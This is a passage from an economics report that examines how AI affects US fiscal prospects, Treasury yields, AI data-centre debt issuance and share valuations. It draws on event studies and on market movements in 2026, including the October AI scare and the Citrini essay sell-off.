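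Published budget estimates mostly show that associated costs would reduce the windfall from AI but not eliminate it. According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, the Budget Lab at Yale finds that AI could reduce annual deficits by 1.6 percentage points of GDP, or by 0.8 points if the government supports displaced workers. Fortune (2026) reports that, in the Yale scenarios, AI fully reverses the rise in debt only if the government gives those workers no help. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, adds other costs that AI might bring, such as those of longer lives, higher interest payments and an arms race. According to Bove (2026), AI could save $2.2 trillion by 2036, but these side effects could cancel more than half of that.

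In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a harsher case in which many workers lose their jobs permanently and income moves almost entirely to the owners of capital. Even then, federal debt is about 126% of GDP in 2056, compared with 175% in CBO's projection, according to an interview with Elmendorf in Columbia Gorge News. The ratio is lower because the economy is much larger. A government that had to support as many people after a smaller productivity gain would be in a much worse position.

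### Default insurance and company bonds

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of US default insurance around model releases. This is weaker evidence against the fiscal explanation than it seems. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig studied days on which investors learned about future deficits, and found that bad news raised Treasury yields but had no systematic effect on the price of default insurance.

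A government that borrows in its own currency can usually avoid default by letting inflation reduce the real value of its payments. The yield then rises because investors expect more inflation, want a larger term premium, or value Treasuries less for their safety. Kung and colleagues attribute about 39% of the typical response to inflation, 44% to the term premium and 17% to the value of safety. None of these would make default insurance pay out. This defence of the theory is reasonable, but it means that default insurance prices can hardly be used to refute it.

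Corporate bonds aren't much better as a test. Lower expected inflation and a lower term premium should reduce companies' borrowing costs too, so the fall in corporate yields around releases is compatible with safer government debt. Only the 17% of the effect that comes from the special safety of Treasuries should change the gap between Treasury and corporate yields. For a nine-basis-point fall in Treasury yields, that is 1.5 basis points, far too little to detect among changes in companies' default risk. Kung and colleagues do find that the gap between Treasuries and the safest corporate bonds widened slightly.

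Open-weight models fit the theory less well. Björkegren found that yields rose around their releases, with a similar pattern in Treasuries, TIPS and corporate bonds. But a free model that makes workers more productive should help the budget in much the same way as a proprietary one. Investors might expect open models to produce less taxable profit, but that wouldn't obviously leave public finances worse off than if there were no new model.

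Comparing countries would be a stronger test than looking at more US prices. If fiscal risk explains why yields fell on AI news, such news should lower yields most where debt is large, taxes are progressive and government spending doesn't rise with growth. Government bonds in countries with little debt should hardly benefit from lower fiscal risk, although their yields would still respond to the safe global interest rate.

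### Two ways of pricing the same debt

*America's Risky Debt* (Lustig, 2026) argues that investors and policymakers now use different models of US government debt. Most central-bank models assume that taxes will eventually cover whatever the government borrows, so news about deficits shouldn't move yields much. If yields jump anyway, officials suspect a fault in how the market works, such as dealers lacking room on their balance sheets, and the central bank buys bonds to restore order. Lustig argues that investors expect to bear part of the cost of deficits themselves, so a jump in yields may be a correct response to bad news.

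His main evidence is how Treasuries responded to deficit news. On days with major deficit news between 1997 and 2022, the ten-year yield rose by a total of about 4.3 percentage points, and the Treasury portfolio lost about 21% of its value. Yields barely reacted before 2020, so almost all of the effect comes from three years that included a pandemic and a surge in inflation. That is a short and unusual period from which to conclude that investors have permanently changed how they think.

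Treasuries have also lost much of their price advantage over similar bonds. Before the 2008 crisis, investors accepted yields about 30 to 60 basis points lower on Treasuries than on the safest corporate bonds, after adjusting for default risk. Since 2022 that gap has been close to zero. Treasury and share prices have tended to fall together, which makes Treasuries less useful as insurance against stock losses. Lustig accepts that supply shocks such as tariffs could make them fall together even if investors had no new doubts about the debt.

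Earlier work by Lustig is hard to reconcile with the $1.3 trillion estimate. Jiang, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2019) found that US debt was worth far more than the surpluses investors could reasonably expect. *What Drives Variation in the U.S. Debt/Output Ratio?*, by Van Nieuwerburgh, Xiaolan and colleagues, found that the debt's value responded surprisingly little to economic fundamentals. If investors ignored the budget for decades, they might also ignore AI's effect on it. Kung and colleagues' argument depends on investors having started to pay attention around 2020, and Lustig's evidence on deficit news is the best reason to think they did.

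Central bank intervention can hide investors' attention to government finances. In March 2020 the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 68 basis points in eight trading days, although frightened investors usually buy Treasuries. Hedge funds were selling bonds they had bought with borrowed money, and Congress was preparing enormous spending. The Fed bought $1.6 trillion of Treasuries and the market calmed down. Lustig thinks the purchase was necessary but that fiscal news had started the rise in yields, and he sees the same sequence in Britain in September 2022. The government announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts, and the ten-year yield rose from about 3.5% to above 4.5% within four trading days. Pension funds then had to sell bonds to cover losses on leveraged positions, until the Bank of England intervened. Insurance against a British government default did become more expensive, so its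 price can react to fiscal news.

If a central bank buys bonds whenever there is bad fiscal news but does nothing after good news, yields become a biased measure of what investors believe. Disappointing news about AI that worsened the budget outlook might then barely move long-term yields. Such purchases probably didn't distort the AI event studies much, because the Fed was reducing its bond holdings for most of the period they cover. The bias could matter a great deal in a crisis, when economists most need to know what investors believe.

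### Inflation and financial repression

Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, treat inflation as a form of default and conclude that much of the long fall in yields came from growing trust that governments wouldn't inflate their debts away. The average inflation-adjusted yield on short-term Treasuries dropped from 2.87% in 1984–2000 to −0.53% in 2001–2021. If the true safe rate had fallen that far, share prices should have risen sharply relative to dividends, but the ratio rose only from about 42 to 51. British data support this conclusion. In the 1980s and 1990s, ordinary government bonds earned almost twice as much after inflation as inflation-linked ones, and this premium later disappeared.

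On this view, part of the yield that economists had taken for a real return was compensation for inflation risk. Using TIPS should solve the problem, but Miller and colleagues doubt that it still does. Both ordinary and inflation-linked yields rose after 2021, which they think could mean that investors now fear losses on every kind of government debt. If so, some of the rise in real yields is unrelated to growth. Tighter monetary policy would produce the same rise, however, so this interpretation is far from certain.

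A government can also break the link between growth and yields by financial repression, which means arranging to borrow below the market rate, for example through central-bank purchases or rules that encourage banks to own government bonds. Suppose the government pays 3% on all its debt while inflation is 6%, real growth is 2% and the primary budget balances. The ratio of debt to GDP then falls by nearly 5% a year. If investors could insist on a real return of 2.5%, the government would pay about 8.7%, and the ratio would rise slightly. Because the government has imposed the 3% yield on savers, an economist can't infer expected growth from it.

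Lustig estimates that inflation cost American bondholders about a third of their real wealth while the Fed capped yields in the 1940s. Japan's central bank came to own more than half of the country's government bonds, and yields stayed low even though gross public debt exceeded 225% of GDP.

Investors today have some reason to consider a milder version in the US. Interest takes about a fifth of federal revenue, according to Bales. President Trump has called for a policy rate of 1% to reduce the government's interest bill. Zawya's *High Treasury yields could slow AI boom* raises the possibility that the Fed will also come under pressure to control long-term yields. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already tried to lower long-term yields by buying back bonds. A hostile opinion piece in The New Republic (2026) describes this effort as failing.

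## Data-centre borrowing and the rise in yields in 2026

AI can raise bond yields in two ways. In the Ramsey argument, households that expect to be richer save less, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. But companies can also push yields up by borrowing heavily to build data centres, even if households don't change their plans. The difference matters for interpreting 2026, when the ten-year Treasury yield rose by more than a percentage point while technology companies borrowed record amounts.

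### Saving less or borrowing more

In an economy that doesn't borrow from abroad, saving has to equal investment, and the real interest rate adjusts until it does. Suppose each extra percentage point on the real rate raises saving by 0.5% of GDP and reduces investment by 1% of GDP. If companies decide to spend an extra 1.5% of GDP on data centres, the rate has to rise by

1.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 1 percentage point.

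If households instead cut their saving by 1.5% of GDP, the interest rate also rises by one percentage point. An economist couldn't tell from yields alone which had happened, but could tell from investment, which rises by 0.5% of GDP in the data-centre boom and falls by 1% of GDP when households save less.

Companies are demanding more capital to invest in AI, whatever households are doing. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. By June 2026, the annual rate for AI companies was $750 billion to $850 billion, according to an investment manager quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). The two figures may not cover exactly the same firms, but the increase is more than 1% of US GDP.

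Yields rise when companies borrow to build data centres, whether or not the data centres ever make a profit. In the late 1990s, US telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and several of the largest were bankrupt by 2002. Yields that are high because of AI investment therefore show that AI companies and their lenders expect to make money. They may be wrong, and even if they are right, the economy may not grow much faster, because a company can profit from a data centre by taking customers from its rivals.

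### How AI debt affects Treasury yields

The most detailed account of this borrowing is *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, published in February 2026 by De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. The paper is about duration, a measure of how much a bond's price falls when yields rise. Investors will hold only so much of this risk at a given price, so if companies sell more long bonds, investors want a larger term premium on all long bonds, including Treasuries.

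The simplest way data-centre borrowing could raise yields is through the sale of long corporate bonds. Data centres last for many years and their income doesn't vary much with interest rates, so their owners prefer long-term borrowing at a fixed rate. De Vere and colleagues expected AI companies with good credit ratings to issue about $300 billion of bonds in 2026. These bonds would carry as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, or about an eighth of the risk in all new Treasury debt. By June, Ramaswamy had raised his estimate of this share to roughly 15%.

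AI companies also borrow from private lenders, who usually want a floating rate that moves with short-term rates. To avoid that uncertainty, the borrower can add an interest-rate swap, a contract in which it pays a dealer a fixed rate and receives a floating rate that covers the interest on the loan. The borrower then effectively has a fixed-rate loan, and whoever takes the other side of the swap bears the same interest-rate risk as the owner of a long bond, although no bond appears in the statistics. Based on what traders told them, De Vere and colleagues think these swaps may have been equivalent to $50 billion or more of ten-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025. For comparison, the Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in the year to June 2026.

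The third channel is crowding out, which works even if total corporate debt stays the same. Banks and other financial firms sold about 38% of highly rated US corporate bonds in 2025. They generally want floating-rate debt, so a bank that sells a $10 billion fixed-rate bond will usually add a swap in which it receives a fixed rate. The swap removes about as much interest-rate risk from the market as the bond adds. If a technology company sells the $10 billion bond instead and keeps the fixed rate, the added risk stays in the market.

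De Vere and colleagues looked for signs of this in the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates. A large increase in the supply of Treasuries should raise Treasury yields relative to swap rates, whereas a large increase in companies paying fixed rates on swaps should lower them. Both should raise thirty-year yields relative to ten-year ones. On all three estimates of the term premium that they used, the gap between thirty-year and ten-year Treasury yields had become more closely tied to the term premium. The link between the term premium and the gap between thirty-year Treasury yields and swap rates had weakened on two of the estimates and strengthened slightly on the third. This is roughly what AI borrowing should produce, but the evidence is indirect, and bank regulation also affects the gap between Treasury yields and swap rates. The evidence also predates the rise in yields that began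 in late February.

### How much AI companies have borrowed

Estimates of AI debt depend on which companies and loans they include. The main group of companies is the hyperscalers, the few very large companies that run cloud-computing services. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Morgan Stanley had already counted $250 billion of debt by early June, but its figure included a broader group of technology companies and debt markets worldwide.

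Much of this debt is very long-dated. PIMCO calculated, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) on 3 June, that hyperscalers had issued 13% of the year's highly rated ten-year dollar corporate bonds but more than 30% of the thirty-year ones. Alphabet also sold a hundred-year bond in sterling.

Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank said in August that AI-related issuance could reach half of the Treasury's issuance of coupon-paying bonds by the end of the year. His figure is much higher than the Dallas estimate of an eighth, but he was almost certainly using net Treasury issuance (sales minus repayments of old bonds), since the Treasury's gross sales run to trillions of dollars a year.

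The Fed's bond purchases give a very rough idea of how much AI debt could move yields. If holdings of about $4.2 trillion lowered the ten-year yield by one percentage point in 2017, a proportional effect from $360 billion of extra ten-year bonds would be a rise of around a tenth of a point. The effect could be several times larger if investors already expect years of heavy borrowing. De Vere and colleagues cite estimates of $3 trillion to $5 trillion of data-centre investment over three to five years, though companies will fund some of that from profits.

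The figure of a tenth of a point covers only the effect on the term premium. Extra demand for capital can also raise the natural rate, and so raise the short-term rates that investors expect. AI borrowing could therefore raise yields even if estimates of the term premium hardly change.

### How far yields rose, and where

The ten-year yield rose by 1.35 percentage points between its low on 27 February and its peak on 5 October. The rise from early December 2025 to early December 2026 was smaller, but its parts are easier to see. The table's figures come from Vizer (2026), *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, except for the implied rate, which is calculated as if each bond made a single payment.

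| | Early December 2025 | 4 December 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's policy rate | 3.89% | 3.89% | 0 |
| 2-year nominal yield | 3.52% | 4.79% | +1.27 |
| 10-year nominal yield | 4.11% | 5.01% | +0.90 |
| Implied rate for years three to ten | 4.26% | 5.07% | +0.81 |
| 10-year real yield | 1.85% | 2.90% | +1.05 |
| 10-year breakeven inflation | 2.26% | 2.11% | −0.15 |

Real yields account for more than the whole rise, and most of their increase came after May, when the ten-year real yield averaged 2.04%.

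Between 27 February and 23 November, the thirty-year yield rose by 0.66 percentage points, less than the ten-year yield's rise of 0.96, according to Dow Jones' *10-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 4.919%* (2026). The forward rate for years eleven to thirty implied by these yields rose from about 5.0% to about 5.5%.

Yields were high in Europe too. In mid-August, British and German ten-year real yields were around their highest in more than a decade. On 27 November, the ten-year nominal yield was 5.195% in Britain and 3.279% in Germany, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026).

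Estimates of the term premium's role differ a good deal. The ten-year yield rose 51 basis points between 27 February and about the end of May, of which PIMCO attributed 38 to higher expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium. In *Lawler*, McBride (2026) published the housing economist Tom Lawler's comparison of three models for the period from the end of 2025 to 16 October. In the New York and San Francisco Fed models, almost all the rise came from expected short-term rates, while in the Federal Reserve Board's model the term premium explained slightly less than half of it.

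Over the year to late November, however, the New York Fed's estimate of the term premium rose by about 0.36 percentage points, or 40% of the increase in the ten-year yield. The choice of dates may explain some of the difference from Lawler's result. RSM's *The American term premium in three easy pieces* (2026) notes that the term premium fell in mid-October as investors moved from technology shares into bonds, so Lawler's period ended at an unusual time.

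### Five explanations

Manoukian suggested that yields may have risen because investors expect AI investment to raise productivity, which he called "the more positive interpretation" (Yasmin, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, 28 August 2026). The best support for this explanation is that real yields rose while shares reached record highs. But Manoukian gave no test of it, and it fits poorly with event studies of model releases up to the end of 2025. If growing optimism about AI raised yields, yields should probably have risen when impressive models came out, but they fell.

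Lawler points out that expected real rates began to rise at about the same time as AI companies' actual and planned borrowing. Jonathan Hill of Barclays said that rising real yields and contained inflation expectations were consistent with an AI boom that needs capital now but could raise productivity and lower inflation later. His explanation involves both borrowing and productivity, and their effects on yields are hard to separate while companies are still building data centres.

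PIMCO thought in June that the role of AI debt was overstated, because the term premium had risen so little. That judgement came before most of the increase in real yields, and it doesn't address the effect of investment on expected short-term rates. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that hyperscalers' bonds have become riskier and so compete less directly with Treasuries. That argument is reasonable for investors choosing between the two kinds of bond, but it matters less for swaps, which transfer interest-rate risk regardless of the borrower's credit risk.

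**Government deficits.** Chinn (2026), in *Bond Yields*, suggested in late September that tax cuts, war, tariffs and policy uncertainty partly explained a ten-year yield above 5.2%. The US deficit of about $1.9 trillion, or 6% of GDP, is several times larger than AI borrowing. But only a change can explain a rise in yields, and the deficit was already about $1.8 trillion the previous year. Government and hyperscaler borrowing have each grown by something like $100 billion. Investors may still have become more worried about future deficits. Goldman Sachs's trading desk, in a note quoted by Pound Sterling Live, blames both kinds of borrower and calls rates "increasingly a supply problem".

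The strongest evidence that inflation and energy prices pushed yields up is the timing. The ten-year yield reached its low on the last trading day before the war with Iran began, and oil prices have since added to inflation. In *Hot Inflation Sends the 10 Year Back Above 5%*, Kaufman (2026) describes a clear fall in bond prices in reaction to inflation in November, when consumer prices excluding food and energy rose by 0.3% for the third month in a row. However, breakeven inflation is lower than a year ago.

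**Expected central-bank policy.** PIMCO attributed most of the spring rise to investors expecting higher Fed rates, and the two-year yield's large increase supports this. Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that by 1 December investors fully expected a quarter-point rate rise on 9 December. But if the Fed is responding to demand from data-centre construction, expected policy is how AI borrowing affects yields, not a separate explanation.

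*Wall Street Expectations for Treasury Yields* (Chinn, 2026) reports that economists in the Wall Street Journal's October survey attributed the rise in yields since the start of summer to a mix of growth, inflation and fiscal worries. Their forecasts of the ten-year yield in December 2027 ranged from 3.95% to 5.63%, or from near February's low to well above October's peak.

### Comparing the explanations with the data

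Each explanation implies a different pattern across markets, though some of the predictions are loose.

| Explanation | Breakeven inflation | Forward rates beyond ten years | Treasury yields relative to swap rates | Shares | Other countries' yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI productivity | Flat or lower | Higher | No clear change | Higher | Higher where AI should raise growth |
| AI borrowing | Little change | Higher | Lower | Higher while investors expect profits | Higher, because capital crosses borders |
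| Deficits | Flat or higher | Higher | Higher | Flat or lower | Depend on each government's borrowing |
| Inflation and energy | Higher | Little change | No clear change | Lower | Higher, especially in energy importers |
| Central-bank policy | Flat or lower | Little change | No clear change | Lower | Higher if other central banks tighten |
| **What happened** | Fell 0.15 points in a year | Rose about 0.5 points, February to November | Early signs of AI borrowing, from before the rise | Records in August, falls in October | Real yields at decade highs in Britain and Germany in August |

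Lower breakeven inflation is strong evidence that yields did not rise simply because investors feared lasting inflation, but the energy shock could still have contributed by raising real yields. If investors trust the Fed to fight inflation, bad inflation news makes them expect higher real rates without changing their long-run inflation expectations.

A brief period of tighter policy can explain only part of the 0.90-point rise in the ten-year yield. If investors had raised their forecasts of short-term rates for only the next two years, a 1.27-point rise in the two-year yield would have added about 0.25 points to the ten-year yield. The New York Fed estimates that a higher term premium added another 0.36 points. That leaves about 0.3 points for a lasting increase in expected short-term rates. If the term premium hardly changed, as in two of Lawler's models, the lasting increase could account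 for as much as 0.65 points.

Optimism about AI productivity or heavy AI investment should produce a lasting increase of this kind. With γ at 1, the increase would correspond to expected growth 0.3 to 0.65 percentage points higher over the decade, a good but ordinary productivity boom. Growth expectations could well have risen by less, since companies' demand for capital would explain some of the rise in yields. Explosive growth isn't needed to explain any of the rise. Even if the entire 0.66-point rise in the thirty-year yield came from fear of extinction or hope of explosive growth, investors would have gone from ignoring those outcomes to giving them about an 18% chance.

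Borrowing for American data centres could raise yields abroad, because AI companies borrow in euros and sterling and investors move money between countries. But one fund manager told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure spending mattered more in Europe than AI. Investors in late November also expected the European Central Bank to raise rates. Similar rises in yields in several countries therefore don't show that AI was the common cause.

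Deficits, inflation and tighter policy would normally hurt shares, so they alone cannot easily explain the record share prices in August. AI productivity and AI borrowing explain them better. But a large supply of new long bonds should have raised thirty-year yields more than ten-year yields, and ten-year yields rose more. If AI borrowing was important, it probably raised yields more by increasing demand for capital and expected policy rates than by giving investors too many long bonds to hold.

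### The AI scare of October 2026

Mid-October provided a second test, because the inflation news should have raised yields while the AI news should have lowered them. Two US inflation reports came in higher than expected. The same week, bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion.

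On 15 October the ten-year yield fell nine basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield fell ten basis points to 5.43%, while the two-year yield fell only slightly. Yardeni concluded that investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and that strong growth had caused much of the earlier rise in yields. Over the week to 16 October, the ten-year yield fell 15 basis points and the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about 5.5%.

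The episode is good evidence that inflation wasn't the only thing moving yields, but much weaker evidence for any particular AI explanation. Doubts about AI profits should reduce both expected growth and expected borrowing, and frightened investors tend to sell shares and buy Treasuries whatever has gone wrong. Trading positions probably also made the fall in yields larger. EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that funds which had bet against Treasuries were closing some of those bets.

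The ten-year yield fell much further on 22 October, dropping 19.3 basis points to 4.952%, its largest daily move since March 2023. Analysts quoted in MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026) blamed doubts about AI as well as fighting in the Middle East and problems in France. The two-year yield fell almost as much, by 18.8 basis points, as investors questioned how far the Fed would be able to raise rates. The smaller fall on 15 October was concentrated in long-bond yields, which fits a drop in expected AI borrowing somewhat better, though demand for safe long bonds would produce the same pattern.

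Yields apparently fell both on the bad AI news in October and around the impressive model releases in the event studies. These findings need not conflict, because the news was about different things. The October news was mainly about whether the companies building data centres could repay their debts. The release of a new AI model can lead workers to expect that AI will replace them, or bondholders to expect that tax revenue will grow, without making data centres more profitable. A model of yields that classifies all AI news only as good or bad for growth will not capture this difference.

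Inflation news soon began to move yields in the usual direction again. After the consumer-price report in the second week of November, the ten-year yield went back above 5%. It had fallen to 4.92% by 23 November, but rose again as shares recovered and the December Fed meeting approached. On 4 December it was 5.01%, about 0.3 points below its October peak and more than a point above its February low, so the AI scare and the events that followed had reversed less than a quarter of the rise between February and October.

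## What share prices, credit spreads and prediction markets add

By October 2025, investors valued the chipmaker Nvidia at more than $4 trillion, while long-term real yields were unremarkable. Share prices therefore seemed to reflect far more optimism about AI than bond prices did. But a share is a claim on one company's profits, and Andrews and Farboodi (2025) point out in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI* that high prices for AI companies don't show who will benefit. Investors might expect AI to make most people richer, or expect a few firms to collect very large profits.

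### Why faster growth can leave share prices unchanged

A share's price depends on the dividends people expect and the rate at which they discount them. If dividends grow at a steady rate forever,

dividend yield = safe real rate + extra return for risk − growth of dividends,

where the dividend yield is this year's dividend divided by the price. Suppose the safe real rate is 3%, investors want two points more for holding shares, and dividends grow by 2% a year along with the economy. The dividend yield is 3%, so shares cost 33.3 times their annual dividend.

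If AI raises growth to 3% a year and γ is 1, the Ramsey rule raises the safe rate to 4%. Dividends grow one percentage point faster and investors discount them at a rate one point higher, so the dividend yield stays at 3% and share prices don't change. If γ were 2, the safe rate would rise by two points and share prices would fall by a quarter. If γ were 0.5, share prices would rise by a fifth.

Chow and colleagues cite an estimate from mortgage data that puts γ at 10, in which case good news about growth would cut share prices by three quarters. (One sentence in their 2023 paper gives the condition the wrong way round. Prices fall when γ is above 1, as their own example implies.)

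AI companies' share prices may be a poor guide to whether advanced AI is coming, for several reasons. Extinction would make the shares worthless, so growing fear of it could offset growing hope for profits. A government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away profits above some limit. The company that succeeds may also be privately held, so a stock index could miss its gains entirely.

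### Growth, risk and pure discounting

Even so, shares can help to explain why bond yields have moved. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, split the long-run real rate into the same parts as the Ramsey rule:

real rate = pure discounting + γ × expected growth − allowance for uncertainty.

Pure discounting covers anything that makes people value future money less without changing their forecasts of growth or risk. Greater impatience is the textbook case, though Gormsen and Lazarus think international capital flows are more realistic. A rise in pure discounting should have its full effect in lowering share prices, because dividends don't change to offset it. A rise in expected growth should have little effect on share prices, as in the example above. Greater uncertainty lowers the safe rate but raises the extra return that investors want from shares, so its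 effect on prices is also muted or negative.

To estimate the parts, they use professional forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth five years ahead for 12 countries, and they measure uncertainty with option prices. They attribute whatever growth and uncertainty can't explain to pure discounting. The US long-run real rate fell by about 2.5 percentage points between 1990 and 2023. Slower expected growth accounts for roughly 1.5 points of that and pure discounting for most of the rest.

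The best evidence for the method comes from share prices, which are not used to estimate pure discounting. Across the G7 countries, the pure-discounting part of the change in real rates since 1990 explained about 80% of the change in share valuations, while the total change in real rates had no relation to it. Seven countries are a small sample, but within the US, a one-percentage-point rise in pure discounting over three years was also associated with share returns about 19 percentage points lower. Changes in expected growth had no clear effect on US returns.

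Gormsen and Lazarus estimate γ at about 2, roughly four times the average that Chow and colleagues found using the same kind of survey. One reason may be that they use forecasts of interest rates instead of actual yields. A forecaster who believes in the Ramsey rule will predict higher rates whenever they predict faster growth, so the forecasts would show a strong relation even if the bond market did not. Gormsen and Lazarus acknowledge this possibility. If their estimate is too high, they attribute too much of the fall in rates to growth and too little to discounting.

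### Telling hope from fear

Hope of explosive growth and fear of extinction both raise bond yields, but share prices can help to distinguish them. Extinction risk has the same effect in the Ramsey rule as impatience, or pure discounting. The table applies several changes to the example above, with γ set to 1.

| Change | Safe real rate | Price as a multiple of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 33.3 |
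| One more point of growth, shared by everyone | 4% | 33.3 |
| One more point of annual extinction risk | 4% | 25.0 |
| One more point of impatience | 4% | 25.0 |
| Uncertainty moves one point from the safe rate to the reward for risk | 2% | 33.3 |
| Dividends grow one point faster, but the economy doesn't | 3% | 50.0 |

If yields rise and shares fall, investors may have become more afraid of extinction, though tighter monetary policy would have much the same effect. Faster growth is a better explanation if shares hold up as yields rise. In 2026 real yields rose by about a percentage point, while shares reached record highs in August. Growing fear of extinction is therefore an unlikely cause of the rise in yields, unless higher expected profits offset its effect on share prices.

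The last row is the main reason for caution. Share prices rise by half there because companies take a growing part of an economy that is no larger than before. Gormsen and Lazarus cite work by Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson, who attribute about 40% of US share returns since 1989 to unexpected increases in the share of income going to profits.

### Which companies gain

Economists can learn more about what investors expect AI to do by comparing companies. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, asked a language model which of 19,265 work tasks ChatGPT could help people do more effectively. They combined the answers into a score for each of 923 occupations, then used millions of online professional profiles to work out how exposed each listed company's workforce was to generative AI.

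In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, shares in the fifth of companies most exposed to AI returned 0.44% a day more than shares in the least exposed fifth, or almost 5% more in total. The gap didn't close afterwards, and it remained when Eisfeldt and colleagues left out technology companies. Job postings later fell by 8% more, and hourly wages by 0.6% more, for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. The companies' owners therefore seem to have gained relative to their workers, because AI could replace some labour.

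A 5% gap between two groups of shares is compatible with any forecast of total growth. If AI moves $10 billion of annual profit from one group of companies to another, the gap between their share prices widens while total profit stays the same. The study also covers only one event, so other news in those two weeks could have favoured the same companies.

Nicola Borri, Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski measure exposure differently in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. Their data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They build one index of AI use from weekly growth in the amount of text processed, money spent and number of users. A company's exposure is how strongly its shares moved with that index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market.

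From March 2024 to March 2026, the fifth of US shares that was most exposed each week earned on average 0.604 percentage points more over the following week than the least exposed fifth. The gap was 0.343 points in weeks without a major model release, and 0.350 points after allowing for the returns on semiconductor shares. It was only 0.293 points when small and large companies had equal weight, so large companies account for much of the result.

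A gap of 0.604% a week compounds to about 37% a year, which investors are unlikely to have demanded as a normal reward for risk. A better explanation, which Borri and his co-authors accept as possible, is that AI repeatedly turned out better for the exposed companies than investors had expected. In that case, the gap measures two years of surprises and is a poor guide to what investors expect next. OpenRouter's customers also include an unusually large proportion of software developers.

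The two measures of exposure rank jobs differently. Eisfeldt and colleagues count legal, financial and mathematical jobs among the most exposed. In the OpenRouter study, exposure is lower for jobs with more analytical work and higher for jobs that depend on communication and persuasion. Older measures of what AI can do in each occupation explain less than 2% of the variation in the OpenRouter measure. These results can both be right, because AI may be very good at a task without raising the profits of companies that employ people to do it. A study's finding about "AI exposure" therefore applies only to the kind of exposure it measured.

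### What AI spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter start from what technology companies spend. They assume that companies invest until an extra dollar of equipment just earns its cost, so a large increase in investment implies that managers believe AI has become much more productive. The calculation needs four years of spending (2024 to 2027, partly forecast), the value of AI equipment before the boom, and the quarter of that equipment that wears out each year:

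rise in productivity = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7 times,

with the dollar amounts in billions. A 2.7-fold increase sounds explosive, but it applies to a sector that produced only about 3% of output before the boom. For the whole economy it means about 5% more GDP by 2030, or 0.8% a year.

Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

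| Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 8.3% |

Only the first row comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they support it with the wide range of published forecasts. The 58% figure is therefore a scenario, not an estimate inferred from investors' spending or trading. Even in that scenario, growth is far below 30% a year.

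The first row may also be too high. Companies may be overspending because they are too optimistic, or because each hopes to win a market that only one can dominate. If a third of the spending is a mistake, the implied productivity increase falls from 2.7 times to about 1.9 times, and the implied GDP gain falls to roughly 3%. Spending also depends partly on share prices, as in Caballero's model of a boom driven by optimism.

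Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026. If investors want a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. But that 8% includes an assumed reward for risk of 5 percentage points. If investors would accept 3 points, the expected growth rate is only about 5%. US companies also spend heavily on share buybacks, which make dividends per share grow faster than total profits.

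Their results for interest rates help explain why bonds and shares can appear to give conflicting signals. If investors are fairly cautious and AI eventually makes up the whole economy, the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point, while the extra return on shares rises by about three points. In the scenario with no further booms before 2031, the safe rate rises by less than 0.2 points. Ordinary changes in monetary policy could easily hide either increase in the safe rate.

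### The fall in share prices after the Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay that gave investors a reason to sell shares. Lichtenberg (2026) describes it as a fictional memo from June 2028, by which time AI has displaced so many office workers that unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38%. The next day the Dow Jones index fell by about 800 points, somewhat under 2%. IBM lost 13%, and the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%, as Small (2026) reported in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*.

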